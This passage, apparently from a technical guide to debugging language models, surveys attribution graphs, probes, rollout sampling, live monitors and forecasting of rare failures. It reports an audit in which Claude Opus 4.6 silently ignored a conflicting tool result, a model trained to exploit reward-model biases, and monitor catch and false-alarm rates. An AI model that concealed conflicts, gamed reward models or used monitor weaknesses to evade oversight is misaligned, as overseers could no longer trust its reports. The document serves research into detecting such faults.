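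People then group features that play the same role. In the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG", three features responded to "Digital" in different contexts. Only the word's first letter mattered for the acronym, so the researchers treated the three features as one unit, called a supernode. They tried to automate this, but no method produced all the groupings they needed. Grouping by hand makes the graph readable, but the user's expectations can shape the result.

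### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have memorised the answer, or it might identify the state first and then look up its capital. In Lindsey and colleagues' graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and "capital" features activate a group that promotes the names of capitals. Both branches lead to "say Austin" features. The graph also has a direct edge from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model uses a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

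The researchers labelled and grouped the features before testing them. When they suppressed "Dallas", the "Texas" features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model give answers that weren't capitals.

To change the middle step from Texas to California, researchers ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and noted which features represented California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento".

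Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) repeated the swap on Gemma-2 2B in *circuit-tracer*. They multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to 10 times their original strength. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30%. Such large factors are common in these experiments, probably because the chosen features capture only part of what the model uses. They also push the model further than any ordinary prompt would.

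The model's answer is better evidence than the weakening of the "Texas" features. Ameisen and colleagues point out that direct edges are almost certain to pass this kind of test, because the experiment repeats the arithmetic that produced them. Results several steps further on are more informative.

Knowing the "capital" and "Texas" branches would help trace a wrong answer to its cause. In *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, Lin (2025) suppressed each step on Neuronpedia. Without the "capital" step, the model answered "Texas", and without the "Texas" step, it answered "Albany", the capital of New York. If a model answered "Texas" in normal use, the "capital" branch would be the first place to look.

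### How often the method works

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published cases are successes, and even in those the graphs explain only a small fraction of what the model did. An experienced user can spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually has the overall picture within one to two hours, though follow-up tests take additional time. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) puts the work at a few hours for prompts of only tens of words, and coding agents work with transcripts thousands of times longer.

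Many of the failures come from holding attention patterns fixed. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War with "(B)", for 1945, the graph traced the answer to a feature for text that follows "(b)". It didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step happened in the attention heads, so a wrong answer would have been just as hard to explain.

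Error nodes caused another tracing failure. The model refused a request for malicious software in which some words had scrambled spelling. Nearly every node on those words was an error node, so the researchers couldn't tell what had triggered the refusal. Unusual inputs are often the ones that need debugging, and a transcoder is likely to do worst on them.

Graphs also omit inactive features, even though a fault may occur because a feature failed to activate. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are on by default and turn off for familiar names. If they turn off for a name the model has no other information about, it may invent an answer. To find these features, the researchers had to compare prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about the invented "Michael Batkin".

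Ameisen and colleagues removed features one at a time from the 18-layer model, on 20 prompts. The effects on other features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence shown in the graph, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The graph predicted effects well in the next few layers but much less well in later ones. It is accurate enough to suggest where to look, but any long chain of causes needs testing before a user relies on it.

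### Tracing attention

An attention head decides how strongly token *d* draws on token *s* from a score of the form

$$x_d^{\top}\,\Omega\,x_s$$

where Ω is a fixed matrix for that head. If features describe both *x<sub>d</sub>* and *x<sub>s</sub>*, the score splits into one term for each pair of features. The number of terms is a problem, since 100 active features at each end give 10,000 pairs for a single head and pair of tokens. Hanna and colleagues cite later work by Kamath and colleagues (2025) that adds sparse autoencoders for attention or the residual stream to the graph.

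In Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6, auditors gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. A log would have shown the mismatch but not where the 491 came from. Descriptions from a natural language autoencoder suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this with an attribution graph. Features for "ends in 91" were active while the model read the question, and when it wrote its answer, it attended to them more strongly than to the tool's result.

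*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces attention without a replacement model. Its method, ACC++, splits Ω into separate channels and measures what each earlier component sends through each one. It then removes the largest contributions until the head stops attending to the token. The removed contributions become edges, and the method repeats the process on the components that sent them. The full trace needs only one forward pass.

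The graphs are fairly small. On sentences where Gemma-2 2B must work out who received an object, they averaged 87 nodes and 215 edges, compared with 688 and 7,086 for the method's predecessor. But automatic labelling found a reliable meaning for only 31% of the signals in that model, versus 63% in the much smaller GPT-2, so the method may be harder to use on large models.

Franco and colleagues also found that GPT-2 used different circuits for the same task depending on the order of the names in the prompt. A debugger should therefore trace the prompt that led to the wrong output, since a circuit found on typical examples may not be the one that caused the error.

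### circuit-tracer and CircuitKIT

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) announced circuit-tracer, a public library for attribution graphs. It builds a graph from a single prompt, displays it and lets the user change features. It works on open models with up to 14 billion parameters, whereas earlier open-source tools stopped at 2 billion. Gemma-2 2B needs a GPU with at least 15 GB of memory, and larger models need up to 40 GB. The library's most useful option for debugging traces the difference between the scores of two tokens, such as the wrong answer and the right one. This cancels influences that raise both scores equally.

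The model must already have transcoders, or someone has to train them. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training takes about 210 hours on an H100 GPU for a 2-billion-parameter model and 3,844 hours for a 9-billion-parameter one. *Risk and Refusal* (2026) studies how models respond to people who express suicidal thoughts. The models in its main experiments lacked open weights or suitable transcoders, so it traced three small models instead. One of these had no transcoders either, so the paper used a related model in its place. A graph of a substitute model may suggest an idea about the original, but it can't locate a fault there.

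Labelling is becoming less laborious. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) has a language model write four or five variants of a prompt with different names in them, to see what each feature responds to. *ADAG* (2026) groups and labels nodes automatically. On the Dallas question in Llama 3.1 8B, steering the group that ADAG labelled "capital city first token" changed the answer to "Texas", which then had a probability of 93%. Steering several other groups left the probability of "Austin" above 94%, so an automatic label doesn't mean the group matters.

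Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, present CircuitKIT, which works with whole attention heads, feed-forward networks or individual neurons and doesn't need transcoders. It offers 13 methods for finding circuits, though only six have been tested beyond GPT-2. Most compare two prompts, which in debugging could be one that works and one that fails. The simplest estimates the importance of the link from component *u* to component *v* as

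$$(x_u - x'_u)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_v}$$

where *x<sub>u</sub>* and *x′<sub>u</sub>* are the component's outputs on the two prompts, and the slope gives the effect of a small change at *v* on the measure of success, 𝓛. The result shows which components matter but not what they represent, so circuit-tracer is better for understanding a fault. CircuitKIT is more useful for repairs, because it can pass the components it finds directly to tools that retrain or edit them.

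### Why Claude answered English prompts in Russian

Language switching in early checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6 is the best-documented case of tracing a fault from activations to its origin, which was outside the model. Given some English prompts, the model switched to Russian, and sometimes to Spanish, Arabic or other languages. One of these prompts mentioned vodka, which suggested a simple association with Russia.

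To find out why a model answered in Russian, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read descriptions of its activations at successive tokens. References to Russian appeared in the descriptions before the word "vodka" appeared in the text, so that word couldn't have started the problem. When they replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. This fitted the idea in the descriptions that the user was really a Russian speaker.

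The researchers looked for the same pattern in five transcripts, which switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, by counting how often the descriptions mentioned each language. The descriptions mentioned the language of the coming answer persistently and well before the switch, but almost never mentioned other foreign languages. If the describing model had just tended to bring up foreign languages, it should have named the wrong ones too.

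The researchers next asked what kind of training could teach a model to guess a user's native language from English text. They suspected pairs in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not, because a model can predict such answers only by using traces of the original language in the prompt. They later found such pairs in the training data.

This is strong evidence, because the hypothesis described an unusual error before it was found in the data. The most direct test would be to train two copies of the model, one with the faulty pairs and one without, and compare how often they switch languages. The case also shows the limits of tracing within a single run, since an attribution graph might have shown which features produced the first Russian word, but not why the model had learned to connect them.

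### Choosing a repair

| Repair | What it changes | Best suited to | Side effects to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the data and retrain | Potentially every weight | Faults learned from bad examples | New faults anywhere in the model |
| Fine-tune on corrected examples | All weights or a chosen part | Faults in a finished model | Overcorrection and lost abilities |
| Edit weights | A few feed-forward matrices | A single wrong fact | Changes to related facts |
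| Steer | Activations in each run | Urgent fixes and tests of a cause | Odd text and lost legitimate uses |

Correcting the data is clearly the best repair for the language fault, because it removes the cause and protects later models trained on the same data. It takes the least work when developers find the problem early, as they did here. Retraining a finished model takes a lot of compute and may change it in ways unrelated to the fault.

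Fine-tuning on correctly paired examples requires far fewer resources. Seth and colleagues also offer a selective version, which updates only the components that matter most for the faulty behaviour. They recommend comparing it with updating an equally large random selection of components. If the random selection works as well, identifying the circuit did not improve the repair.

Steering can take effect immediately. When Hanna and colleagues gave Gemma-2 2B the start of a Spanish sentence about Michael Jordan and set its Spanish features to −2 times their normal value, the model continued in English. A similar change could stop unwanted Russian answers, but it would also keep the model from answering people who write in Russian, unless the software applied it only to English prompts. The model might still take the user for a Russian speaker, which could affect the answer in less obvious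 ways. Steering can also damage the text. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered a poem away from "rabbit" and towards "mouse", one line ended with "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

Editing weights works best for isolated facts. ROME, one of the methods in CircuitKIT, adds a simple correction to a feed-forward matrix *W*:

$$W' = W + u v^{\top}$$

For an input *k*, the edit changes the output by *u*(*v*·*k*). The method sets *v* to respond strongly to the subject of the fact, such as "Texas", and *u* to produce the new answer. The edit also changes the output for any other input that overlaps with *v*. The user should therefore ask the edited model about the same fact in other words, about neighbouring facts such as the capital of Oklahoma, and about questions that depend on the fact indirectly, like the one about Dallas. The language fault affected many kinds of prompts and several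 languages, so a few edits probably wouldn't fix it.

A fault can also have more than one cause. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to satisfy known biases in reward models, the programs that score answers during training. One bias favoured chocolate in recipes. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". Suppressing the features for reward-model biases changed the answer to "vegetables". But the graph also showed a stronger route to "chocolate" that ran from ordinary recipe features and didn't depend on the bias features. A repair that removed only the bias features might therefore fail on other recipes.

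Developers should therefore test the repaired model on new prompts as well as the one that exposed the fault. Rare faults require many runs. If the model originally failed once in 1,000 answers, it must give about 3,000 answers without a failure for 95% confidence that the rate has fallen. The tests should also cover behaviour that must stay the same, such as answering Russian questions in Russian and translating on request. CircuitKIT can run standard benchmarks on the modified model, but a good average score could hide the loss of one of these narrower abilities.

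## Forecasting the rest of an unfinished answer

A debugger can forecast how an answer will end by reading the model's current activations, or by sampling many rollouts and counting how often each ending occurs. Reading activations takes very little computation, so the tool can update its forecast at every token. Sampling takes far more, but it needs no training data, and its estimates approach the true probabilities as the number of rollouts grows.

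Probes and rollouts both estimate the probability of an outcome. The activations don't determine which tokens the software will draw at random, so if 30% of continuations end in a refusal, a perfect reading of the state would also give 30%. Rollouts are therefore useful for training probes, because a label such as "15 of 50 continuations failed" contains more information than the outcome of one run, which may be due to chance.

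### Later words in a single activation

Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Future Lens*, asked how much one activation reveals about the tokens after the next one. They studied GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights and 28 layers. GPT-J continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". They copied the activation at "in" and inserted it at the same layer while the model processed an unrelated prompt, such as "Tell me something about". If the model then wrote "New York City", the information must have come from the copied activation, because the new prompt didn't mention the place.

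Ordinary prompts brought out little of this information, so the researchers trained a sequence of ten artificial token vectors, *c*, for each layer. Training minimised

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\hat y_N(c)\,\Vert\,y_N\big)$$

where *y<sub>N</sub>* is the model's original probability distribution for the token *N* places after the next one, *ŷ<sub>N</sub>* is its distribution after the transplant, and KL measures how much the two differ.

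At the best layer, this method predicted the token after next with 48% accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a table of common word pairs, which predicts each token from the one before. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers, whereas the very next token was easiest to read at the last layer. Accuracy also rose with the model's confidence, from 26% where confidence was below 30% to 95% where it was above 90%. The finished tool shows four anticipated tokens for every layer and position. For "Marty McFly from", some of the later layers show "Back to the Future".

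These figures make the method look more useful than it is. Pal and colleagues tested only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which are easier than average. When they looked further ahead, they gave the model the correct tokens in between. The word-pair table is a weak baseline, since anyone with the full text can run GPT-J for four more tokens and get its exact continuation. The experiment shows that information about later words is present in the activation, which was not obvious in 2023, but forecasting only four tokens ahead is not much help in debugging.

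In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a related method transplants activations from written reasoning into a run where the model must answer immediately. On average, 17% of the reasoning activations in Llama 3.1 8B and 28% in Qwen 2.5 7B enabled the model to recover the answer. A debugger that read one token at random would therefore usually miss the answer, even in a run that would eventually reach it.

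### Planned rhymes

Some activations affect words well beyond the next few tokens, such as the "rabbit" features at the line break in Claude 3.5 Haiku's couplet. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.6, using a natural language autoencoder instead of features. The autoencoder's description of the activation at the line break suggested that the poem would end with "rabbit".

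To test this, the researchers rewrote the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They then steered the model with Δ, the difference between the activations rebuilt from the two descriptions:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

Here *h* is the model's own activation, and α sets the strength of the change relative to the length of *h*. The researchers made this change only at the line break and in one layer. When the change was strong enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, at about equal rates. One line read "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

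Neither word rhymes with "grab it", so a model working from the first line alone would have been very unlikely to choose either. This is good evidence that the activation at the line break influences the end of the poem. But the edit worked only about half the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the plan may matter more at another layer or be spread over several tokens, or that the reconstructor may have lost part of it. A debugger that finds a plan in one activation should show it as a likely ending, since the model may still write a different one.

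A person who saw "carrot" and "grab it" in the poem might well guess "rabbit" too, so the example doesn't show that reading activations gives better forecasts than reading the text. The Jacobian lens is even harder to score as a forecast, because it lists words the model may output later without indicating when.

### Final answers and coming mistakes

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts from activations with forecasts from text. The forecasts used unfinished reasoning to predict the final answers that two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, would give to multiple-choice questions. The questions came from MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science problems.

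Ordinary linear probes on single tokens did little better than chance, probably because the answer is not readable at every token. The researchers therefore used attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token so far. In a simple version, the probe computes

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(q\cdot h_i)}{\sum_j \exp(q\cdot h_j)}, \qquad p = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(W\sum_i \alpha_i h_i\Big)$$

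where *h<sub>i</sub>* is the activation at token *i*, *p* contains a probability for each possible answer, and training sets *q* and *W*.

The researchers compared these probes with two other methods. Forced answering cut the reasoning short and had the model choose an answer immediately. In the text-only method, another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the reasoning so far and reported the answer it pointed to, or "N/A" if there was none yet. On the recall questions, the probes and forced answering were highly accurate from the beginning, well before the text revealed the answer. On the science problems, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually.

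The gap on the recall questions is partly due to the instructions. Boppana and colleagues let the text reader answer "N/A" so that it wouldn't work out the answer itself, so they measured what the reasoning revealed rather than how well a capable reader could forecast. A reader free to use its own knowledge would have got many of the recall questions right before seeing any reasoning. Forced answering is a stronger alternative to the probe, because it needs no training and takes only a few extra passes through the model. But a probe can run continuously with almost no extra computation. Stopping the model once the probe's confidence was high saved up to 80% of the tokens on the recall questions and 30% on the science problems, with similar accuracy.

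How early a probe can forecast the answer also depends on the model. In smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1, the probe could read the answer to a recall question only later in the reasoning. With the smallest version, which has 1.5 billion weights, it started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half. A graph of the probe's probabilities over the course of an answer would be useful. Boppana and colleagues found that backtracking and sudden realisations in the text occurred almost exclusively in answers where those probabilities shifted a lot, although the shifts didn't reliably happen at the same moment as the changes in the text.

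Forecasting whether the answer will be right is more useful for finding faults. Researchers often evaluate such forecasts by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect forecast gives 1. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a probe on the activations from the first step of reasoning had an AUROC of 0.787, against 0.590 for a classifier that used the word frequencies in the same step. On a second model, the first-step probe reached 0.686. The paper calls the signal the probe detects diagnostic, not causal, so finding it doesn't provide a way to correct the answer.

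*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for models that pass their activations through the same layers several times. After 48 tokens, a probe on activations scored 0.758 on answers that had not yet stated a conclusion, compared with 0.515 for surface features of the text. The estimate is rough because only 45 of the 412 answers were wrong.

Word frequencies and surface features are poor substitutes for a careful reader's judgment. The looped-model study concludes that, across questions, predictions from activations are not better than those of every reader of the visible text. A probe might also succeed by recognising hard questions, which any competent reader could do. To rule this out, researchers could sample several answers to the same question and test whether the probe ranks the right ones above the wrong ones. So far, there is fairly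 strong evidence that activations contain early signs of a mistake, but only weak evidence that they reveal more than a good language model could infer from the same text.

Activations may not be enough to forecast an agent's tool failures, because the cause can lie outside the model. They might show that the agent is guessing a file name, but not that a server has just gone down. The text-only predictor used for comparison should also receive the entire log, since three failed calls in a row are a good reason to expect a fourth.

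### Sampling and forking points

Sampling avoids the question of what an activation means. Suppose a debugger runs 100 rollouts from the current token, and 30 of them end in a refusal. The standard error of that estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.3\times 0.7}{100}} \approx 0.046$$

or about 5 percentage points. The estimate will be within one standard error of the true value about two thirds of the time, and within 9 points about 95% of the time. Halving the error takes 400 rollouts. An ending with a 1% chance won't appear at all in 37% of such batches.

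Repeating this at many positions shows where the outcome changed. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, did so with GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. They first generated a base answer by always taking the most probable token. At each position, they listed up to ten tokens with a probability of at least 5%, then sampled 30 continuations from each. A second language model extracted the final answers. The outcome distribution at position *t* is

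$$o_t = \sum_w p(w \mid x_{<t})\;o_{t,w}$$

where *p* is the probability of token *w* given the text so far, and *o<sub>t,w</sub>* gives the share of each final answer among the continuations that start with *w*. Bigelow and colleagues also weight each continuation by its probability. A debugger that draws continuations at random can simply count them, because the likely ones already come up more often.

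One question was to name an American actress born on June 19, 1972. Until token 34, the most common final answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney. The model then wrote "Mia Sara", the name of an actress born on the same day in 1967, and the distribution of final answers concentrated on that name. If the model had written "Robin" at that point, the likely endings would have been completely different. The model's confidence in its answer rose from about 40% at the first token to about 100% at the last.

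Bigelow and colleagues call such a point a forking token. Some forking tokens are much less obvious than a wrong name. In a mathematics problem, the most likely answer switched between $504 and $3,528 depending on whether the model opened a bracket. A reader would have no reason to suspect the bracket, so only resampling is likely to find this fault.

The software can search for forks automatically by measuring how far each outcome distribution is from the first one and looking for sudden jumps. With 30 questions per task, the researchers found at least one jump in 63% of answers to a puzzle about joining the last letters of names, 43% of answers to general knowledge questions and none of the answers about coin flips. These rates may be quite different for current models, which write much longer reasoning.

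The main drawback is that the model has to generate about a million tokens for each answer studied. Running rollouts from each sentence rather than each token reduces the total. A 1,000-token answer might have 40 sentences, and 100 rollouts from the start of each would take about two million tokens, compared with 50 million for 100 rollouts from every token. If the outcomes before and after a sentence differ sharply, the fork is inside that sentence, and the debugger can examine its tokens one by one. Boppana and colleagues credit *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) with using sentence-level analysis to identify the reasoning steps that affect the final answer. But they add that resampling can take too much computation to be practical for models with hundreds of billions of weights.

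Bigelow and colleagues suggest that activations could help predict forks without sampling. Even an unreliable probe would be useful, since the debugger could run rollouts only where the probe's forecast had shifted.

### Drawing a tree of outcomes

A hundred full rollouts are too much to read, so the debugger should group them by what happens in them. Suppose a coding agent has to fix a bug, and its rollouts begin in three ways:

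| Next step | Chance of this step | Chance it leads to a working fix | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the failing function | 60% | 80% | 48% |
| Rewrites the test | 30% | 5% | 1.5% |
| Asks the user | 10% | 50% | 5% |

The overall chance of a working fix is 54.5%, but this average hides the most useful fact, that rewriting the test nearly always ends badly. In a tree diagram, the trunk would be the text so far, and the width of each branch would show its probability. The colours along a branch would show the mix of endings. Where that mix stays the same for several hundred tokens, the tool can draw a single line.

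Unlikely branches need extra rollouts. If 100 rollouts started from the trunk, the model would ask the user in only about ten, so the standard error of that branch's success rate would be 16 points. It is better to start an equal number from each branch and then weight the results by each branch's probability, much as Bigelow and colleagues do with tokens. The display should show the number of rollouts beside each branch, because otherwise an estimate from three rollouts looks as reliable as one from 300.

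For a single answer, Bigelow and colleagues plot one line per possible ending, so a fork appears as lines suddenly crossing or collapsing. They also colour each token by the probability that the outcome changed there. For a long answer, this is probably a better starting view than the tree, which can be kept for the few positions where the lines move.

### How errors accumulate

A forecast of exact wording gets worse quickly with distance. If a method gets 90% of tokens right and its errors are independent, the chance of getting 20 in a row right is

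$$0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$$

or about 12%. Errors are rarely independent, however. Suppose half of all passages are easy, with 99% of tokens right, and half are hard, with 81% right. The average is still 90%, but the chance of an unbroken run of 20 rises to about 42%, almost all of it from the easy passages. A tool's average accuracy per token therefore says little about how far ahead a user can trust it, so its developers should measure accuracy separately at each distance.

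When a forecaster builds on its own guesses, one wrong word leaves it predicting the continuation of a text that the model isn't writing. Rollouts also drift away from the answer the model eventually gives, but each one is a text the model could have written, and the debugger uses only the proportion of rollouts that reach each outcome.

An answer's meaning often varies less than its wording. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, some answers gave Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and others as "New York City", which hardly changed what a reader would learn about him. A forecast that the answer would give his birthplace would have been right in every case. Forecasts should therefore usually be about outcomes, such as a refusal, a wrong date or a deleted file, rather than the next 20 words.

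Forks limit this steadiness, because small risks add up over an answer. If each of 200 tokens has a 1% chance of sending the answer in a different direction, the chance that none does is only 13%. Bigelow and colleagues calculated the chance that GPT-3.5 would finish an answer without drawing a token that greatly changed the likely outcomes. The average chance ranged from 13% to 33% across seven tasks. A single rollout is therefore poor evidence of what the model would usually do, and a forecast made early in a long answer should have a wide margin of error.

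### Live warnings

A probe can also run during normal use and raise an alarm when an answer seems likely to go wrong. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) notes that having another language model read every conversation could double the cost of running the service, whereas a probe reuses activations that the model has already computed. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues report in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that linear probes detected attempts to get around a model's safeguards about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the model's size, with virtually no extra computing.

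Probes that use little computing still make many mistakes. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* trained probes on artificial conversations to recognise ones that could lead to significant harm, then tested them on real ones. The probes performed about as well as medium-sized language models while using roughly a millionth of the computing. But with false alarms limited to 1% of harmless conversations, the probes caught about 43% of the high-stakes ones, according to a forum post of the same name. A Llama model with 70 billion weights caught about 55%.

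Even a much higher catch rate can leave users with mostly false alarms if bad sessions are rare. Reports from October 2026 credited a Goodfire monitor for Kimi K3 with catching 94% of bad sessions while raising false alarms on 8.7% of the others. If a share π of sessions is bad, the monitor catches a share *s* of them, and a share *f* of good sessions set it off, the chance that an alarm is real is

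$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi)f}$$

If one session in 1,000 were bad, a million sessions would produce 940 real alarms and about 86,900 false ones, so only about 1 alarm in 90 would be real. If one session in ten were bad, as might happen in a test designed to provoke failures, more than half of the same monitor's alarms would be real. Developers therefore need to state how common bad sessions are before anyone can tell how likely an alarm is to be real.

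Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more bad sessions. With the high-stakes probes' detection rate of 43% and false alarm rate of 1%, about 1 alarm in 24 would be real, and more than half the bad sessions would go unnoticed. A better solution is to have a stronger monitor check each alarm. Suppose it confirms 90% of the real alarms from the Kimi K3 example and only 1% of the false ones. That leaves 846 real alarms and about 869 false ones, so nearly half would be real, and the stronger monitor would have read only 9% of the sessions. This assumes that the stronger monitor is no more likely to misjudge sessions the probe misjudged than other sessions, which is optimistic. Cunningham and colleagues also report that probes work well as a first stage of this kind.

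The second check could also use rollouts. The debugger would pause the session, copy the state and run 20 continuations. If a bad ending has a 30% chance, at least one of the 20 will almost certainly reach it. For an agent, this again requires an isolated copy of its files and tools.

Developers should set the alarm threshold based on the false-alarm rate over a whole session, because a probe that runs at every token has many chances to be wrong. If errors at each token were independent, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per token would set off an alarm in 63% of harmless 1,000-token sessions. Readings at neighbouring tokens are similar, which lowers this figure. Averaging readings over a stretch of text lowers it further but delays the warning. The delay matters most for agents. A test that scores whole sessions counts an alarm as a success even if it comes one token after the command that deletes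 a database, so tests of live warnings should count only alarms that leave enough time to stop the action.

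## Forecasting behaviour across wide use and after further training

Rollouts cover a single prompt, but prompts vary in wide use, and a failure may be too rare to appear in testing. A one-in-a-million failure would almost certainly not appear in 10,000 tests, but it should happen about 100 times in 100 million uses. If a model passes all 10,000 tests, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000, which would still allow up to about 30,000 failures in 100 million uses.

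### Extrapolating from near misses

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures each query's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the bad output. A test that records only pass or fail can miss the difference between a request the model always refuses and a less safe one that it answers once in 1,000 attempts. For a specific harmful sentence, the software can calculate the elicitation probability from the model's token probabilities in a single pass, even when the chance is too small to observe by sampling.

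The forecast uses extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. It converts each elicitation probability *p* into a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), which rises with *p*. For the most dangerous queries, it assumes that the share *S* of queries scoring above ψ follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

Jones and colleagues fit *a*, which is negative, and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test set. Among *n* queries, the highest score should be near the value that only one query in *n* exceeds:

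$$\psi_n = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}$$

The exponent of the highest failure probability shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the most dangerous of 100 queries has a 10⁻⁸ probability of causing a failure, and the most dangerous of 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved, so the highest probability should be 10⁻² for 10,000 queries and 10⁻¹ for 100,000. A developer who had tested only 1,000 queries would have seen no failures but would still have good reason to expect some in wider use.

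To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries about making each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true highest probability. Over a wider range of settings, the average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), compared with about 250 (2.4 orders of magnitude) for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. These figures are for the probability of producing specific harmful sentences. In a smaller test that sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average error was a factor of about 1.5.

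Small risks can add up across many queries, even when no single query is likely to produce a harmful answer. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing one, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%. The same fitted curve can forecast this combined chance.

The forecasts used only the smaller sets of queries and were then checked against the larger sets. Both came from the same pool, so the test covers a change in scale but not in what people ask. The larger sets were at most 1,000 times the size of the smaller ones, whereas a popular chatbot handles billions of queries.

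### Failures of a kind the test set missed

The method overestimates the danger more often than it underestimates it, which is the safer error. In *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) split the forecast error into several parts to find out why it tends to overestimate. One part comes from fitting a line to the ten highest scores of a small sample, which raises the forecast on average for almost any test size a developer would choose. Another part depends on whether the true curve bends, and can add to the overestimate or partly cancel it.

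Forecasting becomes dangerous when the test set contains no example of a rare kind of failure. In one experiment, such failures made up 0.15% of tasks. A test set of 100 tasks would miss them 86% of the time, while a deployment of 2,000 tasks would include at least one 95% of the time. When the test set misses them, its ten highest scores all come from ordinary tasks, so the line through those scores gives no information about the rare failures.

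Schwarzer and Niekum demonstrate this with a small language model that has a secret password and instructions not to reveal it. Most prompts are ordinary attempts to extract the password, but a few contain text optimised to break this particular model. In one example, the forecast for the worst prompt corresponds to a 35% chance of a leak, but the true figure is 93%.

One proposal is to fine-tune the model, which means training it further, so that its failures become easier to forecast. Without restrictions, this training can improve the forecast by making the model worse. In the password example, the forecast became accurate, but the chance of a leak on the worst prompt rose to 98%. The final version blocks any update that would raise the risk on a task. With that restriction, leaks became far less likely and the squared forecast error fell about 60-fold on a model with 0.6 billion weights.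 The improvement was smaller on a model with 8 billion weights, and both tests used artificial rare failures.

### Making a rare failure common

A developer can also make the failure common first and work backwards. Logit Path Extrapolation, a method from May 2026, does this with a less safe version of the same model, such as one from which someone has removed the direction that produces refusals. It mixes the scores that the two models give each possible next token:

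$$\mathrm{logits}(\alpha) = \alpha\,\mathrm{logits}_{\text{original}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{logits}_{\text{unsafe}}$$

The unsafe model writes the answer at α = 0 and the original model writes it at α = 1. At values in between, failures are common enough to count. Where the failure rate is below 50%, its logarithm falls roughly in a straight line as α rises, so the method fits that line and extends it to α = 1. If the rate were 10% at α = 0.5 and 1% at α = 0.6, the extended line would give the original model a failure rate of one in a million.

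The test on Qwen 3 4B used harmful requests that the model had refused in all of 100 rollouts, and the task was to identify those it would answer at least once in 100,000. The method matched ordinary sampling with up to 30 times fewer rollouts. This measures how well the method ranks requests, which is easier than getting each rate right. The method also depends on the unsafe version failing in the same way as the original. If the original answers only requests disguised as fiction, while the unsafe version answers without the disguise, estimates from the mixture may be badly wrong about the original.

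None of these methods looks at activations. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, tested whether they could help. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* compares two approaches to estimating how often a model outputs a certain token. The first, importance sampling, draws inputs from a distribution *q* that favours the failure, then corrects for having done so:

$$P(\text{failure}) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{failure on } x]\right]$$

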